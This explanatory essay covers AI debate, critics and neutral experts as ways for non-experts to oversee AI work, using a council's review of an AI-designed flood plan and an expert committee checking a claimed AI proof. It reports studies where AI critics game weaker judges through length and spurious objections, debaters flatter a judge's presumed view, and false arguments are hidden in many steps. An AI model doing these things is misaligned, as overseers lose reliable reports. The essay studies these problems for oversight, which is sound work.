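If AI judges benefited from debate as people do, developers could use them to supervise other AI systems cheaply. Carro and colleagues therefore gave the debates from their 2026 experiment to several AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the debates added little new information.

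The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a general belief, true or false. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The models were told both to answer from a given viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, and they may have struggled to reconcile the two instructions.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority gave up correct views more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the whole gain.

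In these debates, one system always had to defend the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement. One AI system solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. The critic was therefore closer to a neutral reviewer than to a rival expert. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, where the judge heard only from the system that had produced the solution.

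The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. Each judge's score depended on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The critic raised the score by 14.0 and 15.7 points in two pairings on the logic puzzles. In one programming pairing, it raised the score by 14.0 points with one set of instructions and 7.3 with a simpler set. The other two pairings showed no clear change.

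In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before, so hearing a second expert, the critic, made their verdicts more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found that this depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. One judge verified the solution in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one.

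In the successful pairings, rebuttals made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit came from having an independent check on the solution. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but it needs further testing because there were only five pairings.

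### Debaters who argue against their own view

A debater assigned an answer may not believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this makes the debater less convincing. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each question before a weaker AI judge.

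All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. This supports the idea that lies are harder to defend, but the judge may also have shared the debaters' views, in which case arguments for those views would win more often even if they were no better. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it. A second AI model, comparing individual arguments, usually rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

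Two other results resemble problems with human experts. When the researchers described a judge who seemed likely to disagree with a model, the model often defended the judge's presumed view instead of its own. A neutral expert who wants more appointments faces a similar temptation to agree with the judge. In debates where one model replied to the other within each round, the second speaker also had an advantage, winning significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not show whether these effects made the judge less accurate.

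### When debate fails

Debate has helped most consistently when the debaters know something the judge does not. If the judge can already see all the evidence, a debater can contribute only better reasoning, and the judge may not be able to use it. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems from their 2024 experiments that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

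A judge with predictable weaknesses creates a different problem, because training can teach the debaters to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved its solution. The judge approved more solutions as training went on, but eventually fewer of them were right. Adding a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept the model near that peak later in training.

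In early trials, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. In one version, the researchers told the critic to act as an "honest broker" who would confirm correct solutions, although its reward was still higher when the judge rejected them. A court would create the same conflict if it asked an expert to be neutral but paid her only when the claimant lost.

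Other researchers have also found critics that win by exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment by Wells and others improved a model's answers to maths problems, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in the same year that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy. Diversity would matter because, as the panels of identical AI judges show, adding copies of a judge does not remove an error they all share.

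A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), because the way it presents true evidence affects how the judge interprets it. In the flood case, one engineer could say that the water had undermined the factory floor, and the other could say that three of its four corners were intact. Both statements would be true, but they might lead to quite different awards.

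Arguments that are too long to check cause the most trouble for the theory. In the example of the 1,000 numbers, the opponent could always find the half that contained the error. In other problems, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, and an honest opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the bad step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance they are all right is only about 37%, but a judge who checks any one step will probably find nothing wrong.

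Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around this problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One system, the prover, divides the problem into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator must give probabilities that hold up under further questioning, but it doesn't have to find the bad step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler method with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Both methods require the problem to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is slightly wrong does not meet this condition.

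## What carries over to a lay reviewer of an AI plan

Courts developed their procedures for human experts, so applying them to an AI system's plan is an argument by analogy, and only parts of it have direct evidence. AI debate has helped lay people answer factual questions, and an independent critic has helped some weaker AI judges. Elasky and colleagues, who tested the critic, leave open whether the benefit extends to tasks that a computer cannot mark. None of these experiments involved approving a plan or compared a neutral report with a joint statement. The only support for those steps comes from the courts, where researchers have seldom been able to measure accuracy.

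### The roles

Suppose a city council must decide whether to approve a plan for rebuilding the city's flood defences. A company that wants the contract used its AI system (the planner) to design the plan. According to the planner's account, the plan reduces flood risk by 90%. A second AI system, working for a residents' group, has written a rival account in which the plan makes the district of Eastfield less safe. None of the councillors is an engineer. The table shows one way to fill the roles.

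| In court | For the council |
|---|---|
| The parties | The company, and the residents who might be worse off |
| The party experts | The planner and the residents' AI system |
| The judge appoints the neutral expert | The council appoints an engineer from a professional society's list, after each side has struck out names |
| The parties pay the neutral in shares the judge sets | The company pays into a fund that the council controls |
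| Disclosure of documents | The company hands over its data, calculations, instructions to the planner and every draft of the account |
| Cross-examination | Both sides and the councillors question the two AI systems and the neutral |
| The oath | A named person at the company signs the account and faces a penalty if it is false |
| The burden of proof | The council decides in advance what it will do if it remains unsure |

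The residents' role may be the hardest to fill. A contested lawsuit always has an opponent, but a council may hear only from the company, because the people a plan would harm don't know about it or can't pay for an expert. The council might then have to pay for an expert to give the opposing view. Some American judges appointed experts for a similar reason.

Disclosure of drafts matters more here than in court. A lawyer who wants fifty opinions has to find and pay fifty experts, while a company can have an AI system write fifty accounts in an afternoon and submit the most favourable. Disclosure is also easier to enforce here, because a computer can log every draft automatically.

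The council could also test for adversarial allegiance in a way courts cannot. Its neutral engineer could tell some copies of the planner that the company had hired them and others that the residents had, then ask them all to assess the same plan. If the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, the planner's assessments would be biased towards whoever hired it. Murrie's experiment could show this bias only in clinicians as a group, but the council would be testing the adviser it was relying on. The test could miss the bias if the planner recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

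### The council's decision, three ways

Floods now reach an average of 200 homes a year in the city. Ten of these are in Eastfield, which has 1,000 homes and a 1% chance each year of a flood that covers them all. The planner's new walls would cut the average in the rest of the city from 190 to 5, but they would also keep more water in the river as it flows down to Eastfield. The annual chance of a flood there would rise to 1.5%, for an average of 15 homes. Both accounts of the walls' effect are therefore right, because the city's total would fall by 90%, from 200 to 20, while Eastfield's risk would rise by half.

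Both AI systems also wrongly assumed that the plan's floodgate would always close. Gates of this kind fail in one flood out of ten, and the rest of the city then floods as it does today. The true average there is 23.5 homes (0.1 × 190 + 0.9 × 5), which makes the city's total 38.5 and the fall in risk about 81%. An older proposal for a fixed embankment, which has no gate, would cut the city's risk by 85% and leave Eastfield as it is. The embankment is therefore better for both the city and Eastfield, but a council that believed the 90% figure would think it had to weigh a safer city against a less safe Eastfield.

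If the council has only the two accounts, many councillors will assume that one of them is false and look for clues about which to trust. A careful councillor might ask whether both could be true, which she can check with simple arithmetic if the accounts give figures for each district, but not if they give only conclusions. The council probably learns that it should worry about Eastfield, but not how much, and it learns nothing about the gate.

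The value of a neutral report depends on what the council asks. If the council asks the engineer to check the 90% figure, she may confirm it without mentioning Eastfield. If it asks for the risk in every district before and after the work, her report will show that the accounts do not conflict. It would also be worth asking her, as Judge Pointer asked the breast implant panel, whether other qualified people could legitimately disagree. But the engineer may take the gate's reliability from the company's file, especially if she has a fixed fee and only a few weeks. She would then repeat the company's mistake, and the council might stop looking for it because it had chosen her for her independence.

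In the third version, the council has the two AI systems write a joint statement and then questions them together. They agree on the figures for the city and Eastfield, but disagree about whether a new bank could protect Eastfield, because the planner assumes firm ground and the residents' system assumes soft ground. A councillor asks each what evidence would change its answer, and both name a soil survey. The council now knows which measurement to order, much as the judge in the school case did when his expert recommended site tests.

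The joint statement also lists the gate among the agreed points. If the councillors ask only about disagreements, they will miss the mistake, and the agreement will make it look more reliable than before. But they now have a list of what both systems have assumed, and they can check some of it without engineering knowledge. The operator of a similar gate in a neighbouring city could tell them that hers had jammed in two of the last twenty floods. A court would call her an ordinary witness, but she may be more useful on this point than a third expert.

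The council still needs a rule for when it remains unsure. A court can dismiss an unproven claim and leave things as they are, but if the council does nothing, floods will keep reaching 200 homes a year. The council would do better to make the embankment its default and require the company to show that its plan is an improvement.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Outside experts have recently reviewed important AI work for people who could not check it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five physicists examined the proof: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, which published the *Statement by the Yang-Mills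 Working Group*.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company, which had a stake in the outcome, asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand its results. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) notes that these experts were often the scholars whose work the AI models had built on. Such scholars are well placed to understand a proof, but they also have an interest in who gets credit for it. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing the first shepherds "necessarily shapes who gets involved first and creates asymmetry of information".

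Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim when OpenAI approached them. They do not explain in their statements of 3 and 25 November how their group of five was formed or whether anyone paid them. By contrast, nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI and other companies on how to release mathematical results are unpaid, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Smaller benefits may matter too. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, mentions a physicist outside the committee who gets an expensive ChatGPT subscription free from OpenAI. A council should ask its neutral engineer about ties like these and publish her answer.

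The committee had a written proof and a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it did not need to check the steps itself. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones, and that the formal and written versions agreed. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also criticised OpenAI's submission for not properly crediting earlier work that the construction relies on.

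So a committee that the interested party had approached did not simply accept that party's test. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the main verdict was favourable. It cannot show how a committee chosen this way would handle a failing result, or how less eminent reviewers who relied on the company for future work would act.

The committee also held back the material while it worked. On 5 November, Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that mathematicians were pressing for its release. The committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but not yet the 1,147-page written proof. A delay gives reviewers time to explain what a result establishes, but it also prevents anyone else from finding what they have missed. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay but accepted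 that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They released everything they still held, marking it as unassessed and noting the problems they already knew about. A council could avoid this dispute by fixing the publication date before it appoints anyone.

### How judging a plan differs from checking a proof

The committee's main finding was that OpenAI's formal theorem was correct but did not quite establish the announced result. Pearl reports a similar concern about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where readers thought Lean had verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI first published. In the council's case, "Flood risk falls by 90%" may likewise be correct without meaning what a resident of Eastfield would think it means. The council's engineer could follow the committee's example and write her own test of success before she reads the planner's.

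Mathematicians cannot leave it to a computer to decide whether formal definitions express the intended mathematics. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a project in which somebody still had to judge this, and whether the definitions would remain faithful as the code changed. A plan can also change after approval. If the company later redefines "risk" to exclude floods below a certain depth, the figure could stay at 90% while the protection gets worse.

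Passing the computer's check also means less when nobody has examined the code around it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, AI-written Lean code needs further tests before a reader can rely on it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers. About 45% included some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

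Once the experts have settled what a theorem means and run such tests, they can rely on the computer to check the reasoning. No program can do this for a whole flood plan. It can verify the arithmetic that leads from 190 and 10 to 200, but not that the ground is firm, the gate will close, or the company will maintain it. Somebody has to find those things out, and some of them will change. A neutral engineer also has no more authority than anyone else on whether to protect thousands of people at the expense of Eastfield. If she recommends approval without separating that judgement from her calculations, she has taken over part of the council's job.

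### Where the analogy breaks

The two accounts and the neutral report might all come from the same AI model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of a plan's faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of the faults. If they share a blind spot that covers 10% of all faults, and their other mistakes are independent, both will miss about 11%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second reviewer will catch nothing that the first missed. The planner may well share the blind spot, in which case the faults it left in the plan are the ones its copies are least likely to notice.

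Carro and colleagues found that two copies of one model could help lay people, but one copy always defended the right answer. If everyone has overlooked the gate, two copies of the planner could debate at length without mentioning it. A different model as the rival should help, and a human engineer or the operator of a real gate might help more.

A human neutral may also know less than the planner. Kagan-Kans describes 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take leading researchers about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of them. When the physicists showed it their own solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle mistakes in theirs, and it turned out to have solved 49. In most of these disagreements, a lay person who trusted the physicists would have been wrong.

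The council's engineer should therefore put her objections to the planner and read its replies before finishing her report. The physicists could recognise their mistakes because they could follow the calculations. If the engineer cannot follow the planner's calculations, the exchange may only give the planner a chance to talk her out of a correct objection. She should publish her original objections along with her final opinion, so others can see what changed her mind.

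In court, the other side can also ask an expert how she arrived at a figure. An AI system can answer the same question fluently, but its answer may not describe how it actually reached the result, just as a judge's written reasons may not be her real ones. The engineer should rely as little as possible on explanations. She could add the proposed walls to her own river model and see whether she gets the same water levels. If only the planner has the data or computing power to do this, the engineer cannot check the most important claims, even with written disclosure.

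In the laboratory, fines made experts more honest because the experts themselves lost money. A fine may mean nothing to an AI system, so it has to fall on the company, which may then check the system's account more carefully. The fine would also have to be very large. Suppose the company wins an approval worth £5 million by falsely denying the danger to Eastfield, and only a flood there within ten years would expose the lie. With a 1.5% annual risk, the chance of such a flood is about 14%, so the fine would have to exceed about £36 million to make the lie unprofitable. Even then, the company could argue that Eastfield might have flooded anyway.

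On the same numbers, the council would learn slowly from experience. If the annual risk in Eastfield stayed at 1%, the district would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a flood. At 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. After ten years without a flood, the council would therefore have learned almost nothing about which account was right, and the walls would already be built.

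The council can get some evidence sooner. Before construction starts, the planner and the residents' system could each predict how high the river will rise at Eastfield in ordinary winter storms once the first section of wall is up. The council could then compare both sets of predictions with the gauge readings, without understanding either model, and stop work if the planner's predictions were too low. This is the kind of track record that Goldman recommends and courts seldom have. But accuracy in ordinary storms is only weak evidence of accuracy in an extreme one, when water might come over the walls.
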